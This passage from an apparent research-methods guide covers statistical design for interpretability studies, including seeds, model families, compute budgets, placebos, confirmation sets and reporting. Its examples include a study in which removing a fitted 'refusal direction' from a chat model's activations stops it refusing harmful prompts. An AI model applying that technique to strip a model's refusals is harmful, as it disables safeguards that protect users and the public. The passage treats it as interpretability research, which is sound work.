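where M is the variance between methods and I is the variance specific to particular combinations of family and method. Four seeds of one recipe leave F, M and I at full size. Two methods in each of two families, with one seed per combination, also take four runs, but they halve F and M and quarter I. The second design can't separate I from S, so at least one combination needs repeated seeds.

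### Steering methods in many families

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from roughly 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Earlier studies had tested each method on only a few models.

The first method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words that became more likely between the two. The table gives the share of probability that the model assigns to true answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

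| Model | Without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The original DoLa study used only Llama 1. If it had added Pythia as a second family, it would have found an even larger gain and might have concluded that the method works generally. But Pythia was the only other family in which DoLa clearly helped, and even there it lowered the score on a second test of factual accuracy.

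The other two methods try to replace the few worked examples in a prompt from which a model normally learns a task, such as naming a country's capital. For a function vector, the researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with examples, then adds the result to the model's activations when the prompt has none. A task vector is the activation from one prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation at the same layer in a prompt without them.

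Da Silva and colleagues counted how often each type of vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the model reached with five examples. Task vectors did so in 35% of model-task combinations. Function vectors did so in 20% with settings close to the original ones, and in 52% after a search over the layer, strength and number of heads. The 52% is optimistic because the search kept the best score on the 50 test items themselves.

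Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as layer count or vocabulary size, and found no clear pattern. So researchers can't yet predict from a model's specifications whether one of these methods will transfer to it.

### What two or three families can show

The simplest check across families is whether the effect has the same sign in each. If each family were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, all f families would agree with a direction named in advance with probability

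2⁻ᶠ

| Families that agree | Probability by chance, direction named in advance | Probability by chance, either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Even when five randomly chosen families agree, the earlier bound for a perfect record still allows up to 45% of families to differ.

Each family also needs enough seeds to determine the sign of its effect reliably. If the true effect is as large as the standard deviation across seeds, a single seed gives the right sign 84% of the time, and the average of three gives it 96% of the time. Five families would then all show the right sign 42% of the time with one seed each, and 81% of the time with three seeds each.

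A claim about the families in a study is much easier to support than one about language models in general. Suppose five seeds in each of three families give average increases of 6 points in OLMo, 9 in Gemma and 15 in Qwen, with S = 20 in each. The interval for each family excludes zero, and the interval for the average of these three is 7.5 to 12.5 points. These intervals leave out F because they concern only these families. For a claim about language models in general, the three family averages are the data points, and the interval runs from −1.4 to 21.4 points. Because that interval includes zero, the researcher can claim the effect only for these three families.

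Even the wider interval assumes that the three families are a random sample, but nobody has a list of language models from which to draw one. Trott points out that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample would be, and compares it with cognitive science, which long relied on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

### Families are not independent

Most language models have similar architectures and learn from overlapping collections of web text, so one family's result partly predicts another's. In the model organism study, the Gemma models went through OLMo's preference training before or while they learned the habits, and Gemini, another Google model, wrote or rewrote much of the habit data for both families. This shared data may partly explain why OLMo and Gemma agreed on some results.

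If two of three families always agree because of what they share, the probability that all three match a named direction by chance is 0.25, rather than the 0.125 for independent families. The design effect applies to related families as it does to prompts from one model. If the effects in any two families have a correlation of 0.5, five families are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of families is equivalent to more than two.

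How a study counts families also matters. Da Silva and colleagues treat Llama 1, 2 and 3 as separate families, which is reasonable because their training differed. But all three come from Meta, and all the models in the study come from only about eight developers.

Armstrong and colleagues account for part of this dependence when they transfer steering vectors and probes between models. Their 110 pairs come from 11 models, so they compute intervals by resampling models instead of pairs, which makes the intervals two to three times wider. Nine of the 11 models belong to the Llama, Qwen or Gemma family, so resampling whole families would probably widen the intervals further.

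Models of different sizes within one family are even less independent, because they usually share their training data and most of their training recipe. A study of several sizes, such as the circuit comparison by Makou and colleagues, can show whether a result depends on size. Trott found, for example, that larger Pythia models develop attention to the previous token earlier and more strongly. But five sizes of Pythia count as only one family when the claim is about language models in general.

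### The case for studying one family in depth

A researcher can reasonably prefer to understand one model family well before trying another. If a method tuned on the first family fails on the second, it is hard to tell whether the effect is absent or the settings are wrong for the new model.

For example, about ten attention heads were enough for function vectors in GPT-J, where researchers developed the method. In Mistral 7B, the vector for naming capitals began to work only with 128 heads and kept improving up to 512. Someone who tested Mistral with ten heads would have reported a failure caused by using too few heads.

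Armstrong and colleagues needed different steering strengths as well. To make a model refuse half of harmless requests using its own refusal direction, they needed a strength of at least 0.1 for one Gemma model and 0.8 for three of the other models. In the largest Qwen model, the direction worked only when they applied it at a later layer. The choice of prompts for matching two models' activations mattered even more. With arithmetic problems alone, the transferred direction had 2% of the effect of the model's own direction, compared with about 102% in the version described earlier. Researchers who used only the arithmetic problems could have concluded that refusal works differently in each model.

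Fine-tuning needs similar adjustment. To give models the cake-baking habit at a rate of about 30% with unmixed DPO, Szablewski and colleagues used 2,688 examples for OLMo but only 384 for Gemma. If they had used the same number for both, the habit would have been stronger in one model than in the other, and they could not have separated the effect of that difference from the effect of model family.

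Further work on the first model family can also correct the original result. Da Silva and colleagues found that the DoLa study had skipped a step that turns scores into probabilities. With that step included, the gain in Llama 1, the first family tested, fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

These are good reasons to tune the method in each family, but they don't justify generalizing from one family. The DoLa failures are fairly easy to interpret because changing the settings made little difference. Da Silva and colleagues also found a likely cause. In the models they examined, true and false answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing layers could do little to separate them.

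A researcher can make a failure in a second family more informative by repeating the same search for settings there, using one set of prompts to choose the settings and another to measure the effect. The study also needs a positive control, a test that should succeed if the setup works. For the Italian vector, the researcher could instruct Gemma to recommend Italian food and check that the grader counts the mentions. Success is easier to interpret than failure, because if a vector recipe tuned on OLMo works unchanged in Gemma and random directions do not, poor tuning is no longer a concern.

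### Choosing the next runs

| Situation | What to add |
|---|---|
| The claim concerns one training recipe | Seeds of that recipe |
| The claim is general, but the interval in the first family still includes zero | Seeds in the first family, because a different result elsewhere could be seed noise |
| The first result is clear, and there is time to tune the method again | A second family with at least three seeds, then a third |
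| The first result is clear, but tuning a second family would use up nearly all the remaining compute | Seeds in the first family, with the claim limited to that family |
| The result comes from a model organism | Another training method with the habit equally strong, then a second family |
| The method failed in a second family with the first family's settings | A new search for settings and a positive control, before any third family |

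## Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher with 120 GPU-hours could fine-tune 20 models and measure each one eight times. In the example below, this gives a much smaller standard error than fine-tuning three models and measuring each one 144 times, or fine-tuning 28 models and measuring each one once. School algebra is enough to find this division, and a researcher can use a similar formula to divide runs between the real experiment and its placebos.

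### Models or measurements

Suppose a fine-tuning run takes 4 GPU-hours. Each measurement takes 15 minutes and involves extracting a steering vector from new texts, testing it on a few new conversations, and recording the increase in the share of replies that show the habit. The true effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training seeds, and repeated measurements of one model have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

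Let B be the between-seed variance, 0.10² = 0.01, and W the within-seed variance, 0.20² = 0.04. If the researcher trains J models and measures each one K times, the average of all the results has

variance = B/J + W/(JK)

Only more models shrink the first term. If training a model costs c₁ and a measurement costs c₂, then

cost = J(c₁ + Kc₂)

A budget of C therefore pays for J = C/(c₁ + Kc₂) models. Substituting this for J gives

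variance = (B + W/K)(c₁ + Kc₂)/C

Multiplying out the two brackets gives four terms:

Bc₁ + Wc₂ + Bc₂K + Wc₁/K

K appears only in the last two. As K rises, Bc₂K grows and Wc₁/K shrinks, but their product is always BWc₁c₂. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. (For a product of 36, 6 + 6 is less than 4 + 9 or 3 + 12.) The best K therefore makes Bc₂K equal to Wc₁/K, which means

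K = √((c₁/c₂) × (W/B))

In the example, c₁/c₂ is 16 and W/B is 4, so K is √64, or 8. Each model then takes 4 + 8 × 0.25 = 6 GPU-hours, so the budget covers 20 models. The variance is 0.01/20 + 0.04/160 = 0.00075, and the standard error is 0.027.

| Measurements per model | Models | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 0.042 | ± 0.09 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.029 | ± 0.06 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.027 | ± 0.06 |
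| 16 | 15 | 0.029 | ± 0.06 |
| 32 | 10 | 0.034 | ± 0.08 |
| 144 | 3 | 0.059 | ± 0.25 |

The three-model study takes 432 measurements and the 20-model study takes 160, but the three-model study's interval is more than four times as wide. The formula for K, the number of measurements per model, doesn't include the budget, so someone with 240 hours should train 40 models and still measure each one eight times.

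### Choosing K without knowing the variances

A researcher rarely knows B and W in advance, and a three-seed pilot estimates them badly, but K depends only on the square root of their ratio. If the pilot overestimates W/B by a factor of four, the researcher will take 16 measurements per model instead of eight, and the standard error will rise by only 5%. An error in B matters much more when the researcher is deciding how many models the study needs in total.

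Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a similarly flat optimum when they ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Here a problem corresponds to a trained model, and each attempt at it corresponds to a measurement. Five attempts per problem are best if obtaining a new problem uses about 88 times as much of the budget as generating an answer. If that ratio is ten times higher, the best number is 16, but stopping at five widens the interval by only 1.3%. If the ratio is a tenth as high, the best number is about 1.6, and making five attempts widens the interval by 9%.

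Zhou and colleagues also calculated the most that repetition could achieve. With a fixed set of problems, going from one attempt each to infinitely many cuts the variance from (B + W)/J to B/J, a factor of

1 + W/B

The median factor was 1.34, so unlimited attempts would narrow a typical model's interval by only 14%. On about 80% of problems, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so repeating them added little. Sampling the answers more randomly would probably raise the factor. In the fine-tuning example, the factor is 5, so unlimited measurements could narrow the interval by 55% compared with one measurement per model.

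Some repetition is necessary even where it adds little precision, because one measurement per model can't separate B from W. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three attempts per problem were enough to estimate both.

A larger pilot can use more of the budget than it saves. *DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that write programs for 3D designs and checked whether each program still worked after its dimensions were changed. On a fixed budget, going from 4 checks per program to 16 raised the error of the overall estimate by 69% for one model and cut it by 58% for another, whose programs took 16 times as much of the budget to generate. Variances and resource use measured in a pilot correctly predicted whether more checks would help in 19 of 20 comparisons. But the full pilot used two to nearly six times the budget of the main study, and always using 16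 checks gave a slightly lower average error than the designs based on pilot data.

### When one measurement per unit is enough

In *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), AI agents received ideas for improving a classifier and wrote programs to carry them out. A new program corresponds to a new model, and running it with another seed is a measurement. Comparing K = 1 with K = 2 in the variance formula shows that a second seed helps only if

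c₁/c₂ > 2B/W

Writing and reviewing a program took 2.6 times as long as running one seed in one version of the experiment and 3.7 times as long in the other. These ratios were below the thresholds for using more than one seed per program, 13.0 and 9.5 respectively, so one seed was best. Seeds mattered little because 69% to 83% of the programs that finished every run had the same accuracy with all three seeds.

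That average combines ideas that differ in how much the seed matters. Results from programs using one type of classifier didn't vary with the seed at all, while seeds caused most of the variation for programs that changed the point at which training stopped. A researcher who studies several methods may therefore need a different K for each.

A more precise estimate doesn't always lead to a better decision. In the first version of the experiment, when Ning and colleagues used the scores to choose among four ideas, testing five programs per idea gave the same average loss as testing one. The interval for the difference was wide, from −0.42 to 0.34 points of accuracy, so a modest benefit is still possible.

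If new units cost nothing extra, the choice is simpler. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, tested whether AI agents could still fix bugs after a program had rewritten the surrounding code without changing what it did. The program could produce as many variants as they needed, so they only had to divide a fixed number of agent runs, R, among them. With K runs per variant there are J = R/K variants, and the variance becomes

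B/J + W/(JK) = (KB + W)/R

For a fixed total number of runs, the variance of the average rises with K, the number of runs per variant, whenever variants differ in difficulty, so one run per variant is best. Running a new variant samples both the difficulty of the code and the agent's randomness, while repeating an old one samples only the agent's randomness. Mahmud and colleagues also prove that the average is unbiased with a single run per variant, because each run has the right expected value.

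They therefore ran each agent once on each of 20 variants of every bug. This design estimates averages well but effects on individual bugs poorly. With 20 runs on the original code and 20 on the variants, a change in an agent's success rate on one bug would have to be at least roughly 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from zero.

### Different scores need different repeats

In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of small agent, one with a memory and one without, to find and pick up a ball in a grid world. Reveron-Fonseca used 30 training seeds for each kind and replayed every saved model three times to separate differences between seeds from luck in the test.

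Luck in a single test caused 25% of the seed-to-seed variation in the gap between the two kinds of agent when the measure was final success rate, and 76% when it was a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had acquired the task. Detecting a 10-point gap in success rate would take 11 seeds with one test each, or 9 with three tests each. For the verdict, it would take 93 seeds with one test each, or 46 with three. Based on the reported running times, using three tests per seed instead of one would save almost no compute for the success rate but about 40% for the verdict.

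The maps add another source of variation. Every agent played the same 64 maps, so differences in map difficulty cancel when we compare agents on those maps, but not when we generalize to new ones. Estimating the gap to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for those 64 maps and 178 for maps in general. Adding maps would be a better use of compute than adding 157 seeds. The fine-tuning example uses new conversations for each measurement, which avoids the same problem with prompts.

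Repeating a measurement reduces noise only if each repeat resamples the source of that noise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examines scores for automatic explanations of a model's features. It attributes 47% of the variance in one score for Apertus-8B to which texts were drawn and 5% to paraphrasing. For another score on the same model, the figures are 8% and 57%. Drawing new texts would therefore reduce noise much more in the first score than in the second.

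### When training takes a third of the budget

If each model needs a 40-hour pretraining run instead of a 4-hour fine-tune, the formula gives K = √(160 × 4), or about 25. A model with 25 measurements takes about 46 hours, so the budget covers 2.6 models.

Training three models would use all 120 hours and leave no time to measure them. Training two leaves 40 hours, enough for 80 measurements of each, and gives a standard error of 0.072. With only two models, the confidence interval uses a multiplier of 12.7 and extends 0.92 either side of the average. This makes it almost useless, because an effect on a share of replies can't exceed 1.

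The researcher then has to change the models, the claim or the budget. These calculations assume the same variances as before:

| Change | 95% interval | What the claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Measure ten released PolyPythias models of one size, 48 times each | ± 0.07 | The Pythia recipe at that size |
| Cut the pretraining run to 4 hours, train 20 models and measure each 8 times | ± 0.06 | The smaller recipe |
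| Train one model and measure it 320 times | ± 0.02 | That model only |
| Find 231 hours, train five models and measure each 25 times | ± 0.13 | The original recipe |

Released models are usually the best choice if their training recipe suits the question. The third row has the narrowest interval only because it leaves out variation between seeds. Someone who trains two models anyway could use the between-seed standard deviation from a larger study, which would give an interval of about ± 0.14. The reliability of that interval depends on how well the larger study's standard deviation applies to the new recipe.

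### Redrawing every random choice at once

The 20 fine-tuned models can differ in their initial LoRA weights, data order and training examples. If the claim covers all three, the researcher should redraw all three for every model. Runs that share a random choice have correlated results, so the design effect applies to them as it does to prompts from one model, and adding more of these runs can't average out the effect of the shared choice.

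Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured this on five tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Their ideal procedure ran a separate search for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for each result, and took 1,070 hours to produce 100 results. When they searched only once and re-randomized everything else for each run, 100 runs took 21 hours, about a fiftieth as long.

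Even 100 runs that redrew only the initial weights were no more precise than about two runs of the ideal procedure. Redrawing everything except the hyperparameters was as good as 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. This took no more compute than redrawing the initial weights alone, so there was no reason to hold the other choices fixed.

The disadvantage is that researchers can't tell which random choice caused the variation. To find out, Bouthillier and colleagues had to vary one source at a time, with 200 runs for each. The sample of data caused the most variance, usually more than twice as much as the initial weights. The separate variances didn't add up to the total, because the sources were not independent.

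A grid can separate two sources of variance with fewer runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combines three data draws with eight training seeds and finds that the seed explains at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest comes from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. However, three draws give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between draws.

Attributing variation to its sources also makes the average less precise. Suppose half of B in the fine-tuning example comes from the choice of training examples. If the researcher draws four training sets and fine-tunes five models on each, instead of drawing a new set for each of the 20 models, the standard error rises from 0.027 to 0.042. This design makes sense only if the researcher wants to know where the variation comes from. If the claim is about one dataset, the researcher should keep that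 dataset fixed, because new ones would add variation that is irrelevant to the claim.

### Real runs and trained placebos

Using 30 seeds per agent, Reveron-Fonseca showed convincingly that agents with memory did better by about 25 percentage points, but more seeds could not have shown why. In a second experiment on new maps, agents with memory succeeded 95.0% of the time and agents of similar size without it 65.1%. Memoryless agents that were told how much time had passed in each episode succeeded 91.7% of the time. This extra control showed that most of the apparent benefit of memory came from knowing the time.

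To divide compute between real runs and trained placebos, let n_R and n_P be the number of runs in each arm, s_R and s_P their standard deviations, and c_R and c_P the cost of one complete run, including measurements. The difference between the averages has

variance = s_R²/n_R + s_P²/n_P

and the total cost is n_Rc_R + n_Pc_P. Multiplying the variance by the cost again gives two constant terms and two that change in opposite directions. Making those two equal gives

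n_R/n_P = (s_R/s_P) × √(c_P/c_R)

The arm whose results vary more should get more runs, and so should the arm that uses less compute per run. If both arms have the same spread and use the same compute per run, they should get the same number of runs.

A large difference in compute per run matters most. In the model organism study by Szablewski and colleagues, integrated DPO took 16 GPU-hours per run and ordinary fine-tuning took half an hour. If results vary equally between runs of each method, a comparison should use √32, or nearly six, ordinary runs for each integrated one. Ignoring the compute needed for measurement, 120 GPU-hours are enough for seven runs of each, or for six integrated runs and 36 ordinary ones. The second split makes the standard error of the difference between the methods about 18% smaller.

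In the 120-hour fine-tuning example, suppose the placebos vary less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.10. With eight measurements per model, the variance of one model's average is 0.01 + 0.04/8 = 0.015 for a real run and 0.0025 + 0.04/8 = 0.0075 for a placebo. Real runs and placebos use the same amount of compute, so the best ratio is √(0.015/0.0075), or about 1.4 real runs per placebo.

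### A plan for 120 hours

| Item | Design | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Real seeds, first family | 8 models, 8 measurements each | 48 |
| Trained placebos, first family | 6 models, 8 measurements each | 36 |
| Real seeds, second family | 3 models, 8 measurements each | 18 |
| Random directions | 4 in each of the 11 real models, one measurement each | 11 |
| Settings and a positive control for the second family, and failed jobs | As needed | 7 |

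At $2 an hour, this costs $240. The standard error of the main effect is 0.043, compared with 0.027 if all the compute had gone to real seeds in the first family, but the researcher can also answer several other questions. The next table gives the true effect or difference that the study would detect 80% of the time, with a separate two-sided test at the 0.05 level for each question.

| Question | Detectable size |
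|---|---|
| Does the vector have an effect in the first family? | 0.14 |
| Does it have a larger effect there than random directions? | 0.18 |
| Does it have a larger effect there than the vectors from placebo models? | 0.17 |
| Does the effect differ between the two families? | 0.26 |
| Does the vector have an effect in the second family, judged alone? | 0.40 |

The comparison with random directions treats each of the eight models as one pair and assumes that the random directions have similar true effects. If those effects differ widely, the comparison will detect only larger effects.

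The second family gets too few seeds for a convincing test, but it can still show the direction of the effect. If the true effect there is 0.14, the average of three models will have the right sign about 98% of the time. Dropping that family would free enough hours for two more real runs and two more placebos in the first, but this would lower the detectable difference between real and placebo runs only from 0.17 to 0.15. Unless the claim is limited to the first family, keeping the second is a better use of those hours.

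Two families can't support a general claim about language models, and without trained placebos in the second family, the study can't show that training on the habit created the vector there. With four random directions per model, the p-value for any single model can't fall below 0.2. Even if the vector works in all eight models of the first family, it could fail in up to 31% of new seeds. The study would usually miss a true effect of 0.05. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 50 real models in the first family, or 300 GPU-hours, not counting placebos.

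## Fixing the analysis, adding seeds and reporting the result

After dividing the compute, the researcher should first run the experiments most likely to end the project, because they need only one model and a few minutes of GPU time.

### An order of work

| Step | For the steering study | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One seed | Fine-tune one model and check that it recommends Italian dishes | The habit is missing |
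| Cheap placebos | Compare its vector with at least 19 random directions | Several random directions do as well |
| Written rule | Record the claim, the measure, the number of seeds, the threshold and the reasons for excluding a run | No affordable number of seeds could meet the rule |
| Main seeds | Train new models and run the fixed analysis once | The result misses the threshold |
| Confirmation | Repeat the analysis on untouched seeds or another model | None |

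The model from the first step should not count among the main seeds, because the researcher would have ended the project if that model had done badly. If the researcher continues only when the first result is above the true average, that result will be 0.8 standard deviations too high on average. Including it as one of three seeds would raise the reported mean by 0.27 standard deviations.

Leung (2026) worked in roughly this order, on one 8 GB GPU, in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?* Earlier research had found that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless ones. Leung computed the direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions.

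Leung wrote the decision rule into the code before running any model. Removing the direction had to lower refusals of harmful prompts by at least 50 percentage points from the baseline, and by at least 25 points more than removing a random direction did. Adding it had to raise refusals of harmless prompts by the same margins.

The first model, Gemma 3 1B, refused only about 40% of harmful prompts at baseline, so its refusal rate could not fall by 50 points. The program returned "no baseline refusal", and Leung switched models instead of relaxing the threshold. A written rule should include such an outcome, because tests on a model that rarely refuses can't establish whether a refusal direction exists.

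The second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, passed:

| Share of prompts refused | No edit | Fitted direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, direction removed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts, direction added | 16% | 84% | 9% |

With a second seed, the fitted direction gave 12% and 94%, and a random direction gave 100% and 19%. The new seed changed the sample of instructions and the direction fitted to them, but not the trained model.

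The placebo is the study's weak point. Leung used one random direction per seed, and removing it changes very little because removal deletes only the part of the activations that lies along that direction. Matching the random direction's length to that of the fitted direction has no effect on removal, though length does matter when adding a direction. A direction fitted to shuffled labels would have been a stricter test.

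### Confirming on data nobody has seen

If there is no effect, trying 20 independent analyses gives a 64% chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level. Any analysis that is significant has only a 5% chance of being significant again on new data.

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tested whether a model represents an operation such as "next" in a similar way for numbers and letters. For example, Shan recorded how the activations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model differed between finding the number before 3 and the number after 3. Shan then added that difference to the model's activations while it was finding the letter after i, to see whether its answer would shift from j towards h.

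The tasks had proved workable on a smaller model. The larger model then met the accuracy standard in only 11 of 36 task conditions, so Shan cancelled the intervention planned for that stage and redesigned the study. In the new plan, Shan fixed 36 candidate combinations of wording, symbols and operations, along with the controls and tests, before the confirmation data became available.

Five candidates passed on the first set of data, which Shan also used to choose the layers. Three passed on the confirmation set, but only one of them had also passed on the first set (p = 0.007 after Holm's correction). A study without a confirmation set would have reported five successes.

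Shan's correction may have been stricter than necessary. Four candidates dropped out, two of them because the model no longer did the task accurately enough. The other two had p-values of 0.003 and 0.011, which missed the threshold after correction for all 36 candidates. Correcting only for the five that had passed the first stage would have put both below 0.05, though Shan's rule had other conditions too. A researcher who plans to confirm only the candidates that pass the first stage can write the smaller correction into the rule.

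Both data sets came from one model, so the confirmation supports a claim about that model only. Shan also repeated the test of the successful candidate with a second software library and got the same estimates, which checks the code but adds no new data. The controls limit the claim further, because adding the difference for the wrong operation still produced about half of the effect. Shan kept the plan in a private record, which outsiders can't check as easily as a public registration.

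The confirmation test needs enough seeds of its own. If it and the main test each have 80% power, a real effect passes both only 64% of the time.

### Adding seeds until the test passes

A researcher who gets p = 0.12 from three seeds might add two more, get 0.08, and add another two. Each new test is another chance of a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how much the false positive rate rises when researchers test after each of several equal batches of data.

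| Planned tests | False positives if each test uses 0.05 | Threshold per test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.022 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |

The last column gives a simple correction, but the researcher must fix the number of tests in advance. In Pocock's example, a cancer trial had five planned tests. By the end, tumours had shrunk in 34% of patients on one treatment and 53% on the other, with a p-value of 0.04. That would have been significant if the trial had planned only one test, but with five the threshold was 0.016, so Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

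These figures assume a normally distributed outcome with a known spread, so they are approximate for a handful of seeds. An exact test can also have too few pairs to reach the threshold. With two planned tests, the threshold is 0.029, but six pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.031, so the first test would need at least seven pairs.

Adding data after a near miss is especially risky. Suppose there is no effect, but eight seeds give p = 0.08. If the researcher adds two seeds at a time, retests each time and stops at a total of 16, the chance of reaching 0.05 along the way is about one in three. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see adding participants and retesting as a legitimate way to gain power, and *Big little lies* cites a survey in which 15.6% of respondents admitted to stopping data collection once a result became significant.

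Stopping early because the results look poor doesn't create false positives, since the researcher then claims nothing. Adding a fixed number of seeds under a written plan is also fine if the researcher reports whatever they show. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, describes adding three training seeds for each of four models in this way. All 12 runs finished and were included in the analysis, and the paper discloses that two started before the plan was final. The new seeds made the interval slightly wider because they added a source of variation the original interval had left out.

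### Reporting the best seed

The best of three seeds overstates the true mean by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best of ten by 1.54. In the steering example, even if the vector had no average effect, the best of ten seeds would show an increase of about 7 points, more than the real average of 6.

A comparison has the same bias when one method gets more attempts than the other. Comparing the best of ten tries at a new method with one run of the old one gives the new method an expected advantage of 1.54 standard deviations, even if the two are equally good. Giving both methods ten tries removes this advantage only if their results vary equally, because the best result is further above the mean for the more variable method.

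Choosing the best seed is legitimate when the goal is to get one good model. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists model selection among the safe uses of seeds. The researcher should then retest the chosen model on new prompts, because its first score is probably too high, and should limit the claim to that model.

The first seed can be unusual even if nobody selected it. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, seed 0 was the original run, which used the first prompts in the file instead of a random sample. For the sentiment task, its smaller samples contained only positive reviews. As the sample grew, the results for seed 0 rose and fell in a way not seen with any other seed.

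Seeds that are meant to differ can also turn out to be the same. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) calculated its seeds with a formula, and a later audit found 558 control seeds that were each used for two to four records, so records with the same seed got identical random draws. Printing every seed the program uses and checking for duplicates takes a few minutes.

### Choosing the analysis afterwards

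An interpretability result depends on many decisions that could reasonably have been made differently. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured their combined effect on circuits for the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. After registering the plan, Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published code. This gave 1,320 circuit searches. Applying different metrics and size thresholds to each search gave 15,840 complete analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

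A program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, many components", of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28%) placed it in late layers.

Mahale also calculated how often two analyses would disagree if everyone made the same decision on one of the seven choices:

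| Choice held fixed | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Evaluation metric | 59% |
| Ablation method | 70% |
| Search objective | 70% |
| Size threshold | 71% |
| Type of altered prompt | 71% |
| Prompt wording | 72% |
| Seed | 73% |

The seed redrew the prompts, and holding it fixed removed less than a tenth of a percentage point. Running more seeds therefore makes the result of one analysis more precise without testing whether a different analysis would agree. A researcher could run a hundred seeds with one metric, get a narrow interval, and still disagree with someone who used another metric.

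The 73% probably overstates how much careful researchers would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits of that size were correct about 51% of the time, close to guessing between the two names. Many researchers would have rejected them. About half of the circuits also came from one of the four metrics, because the others usually produced none that met the threshold. Among circuits of equal size, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, but researchers can't fix the size in advance because it results from the analysis. The study covers one model and one task, and it did not retrain the model.

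Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found a similar problem in the choice of token at which to ablate an SAE feature, a choice that researchers rarely notice. To test whether a feature matters, they usually ablate it at the token where it is most active and measure the change in the model's predictions. But each SAE has its own activations, so which token is used depends on the SAE.

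Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each. For any two of them, the selected token matched for only 14% of features. When each SAE used its own tokens, differences between SAEs in how much a given feature mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variance in one Gemma model and 11.9% in another. When all six used the same tokens, these figures fell to about zero and 2.4%. More text made the problem worse because it added more candidate tokens. Noël had earlier concluded that a feature's causal importance isn't a property of the feature, but withdrew this because it had depended on letting each SAE use its own tokens.

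Researchers running a small study can guard against this with little extra work. They choose one main analysis in advance, including any cutoff, such as the 0.8 overlap sometimes proposed for calling a circuit stable. They then repeat it on the saved models with a few reasonable alternatives, such as another grader or a neighbouring layer, and report every version. If the effect appears only with one grader, they should name that grader in the claim.

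### What to report

There seems to be no audit of how many seeds interpretability papers use. The closest is *We need to talk about random seeds*, which examined 85 articles on language processing. More than half used seeds in a way it classifies as risky, because they either relied on one fixed seed or varied only the seed when comparing methods. *Trustworthy Model Evaluation on a Budget* (Fostiropoulos, Brown and Itti, 2023) cites earlier work showing that most experiments at leading machine-learning conferences used fewer than 50 trials. Noël checked five papers that ablate single SAE features, and none reported the token at which the effect was measured.

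This template covers what a reader needs to judge a small study. The entries are invented, except for the five results from the steering example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What each seed redrew | The starting LoRA weights and the order of the examples; the training set and test prompts stayed fixed |
| Seeds used | 1 to 5, chosen in advance; the pilot used seed 0 and is not included |
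| Result for every seed | 0, 4, 6, 8 and 12 points; mean 6, 95% t-interval 0.4 to 11.6 |
| Placebos | 99 random directions in each model and three placebo fine-tunes |
| Runs discarded | One, which ran out of memory before producing a result |
| Tests on accumulating data | One, after the fifth seed |
| Analyses tried | Three steering strengths on separate prompts, then one on the test prompts; two graders |
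| Compute | 14 A100-hours, including 3 on failed jobs and 2 on the pilot |

The first row matters most when different experiments use seeds differently. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) has a table that lists each experiment's seed and where the code sets it, and shows that the probes in the main experiment had no fixed seed. *EVAF* (2026) lists the number of seeds for every condition, from one to five, so readers can see which comparisons are weakest.

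With so few seeds, printing every value takes less space than describing the distribution. The same is true of placebos that take too much compute to run many times, such as three shuffled fits. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* asks researchers who score feature descriptions to state how many random samples of text they used, and to acknowledge using only one as a limitation.

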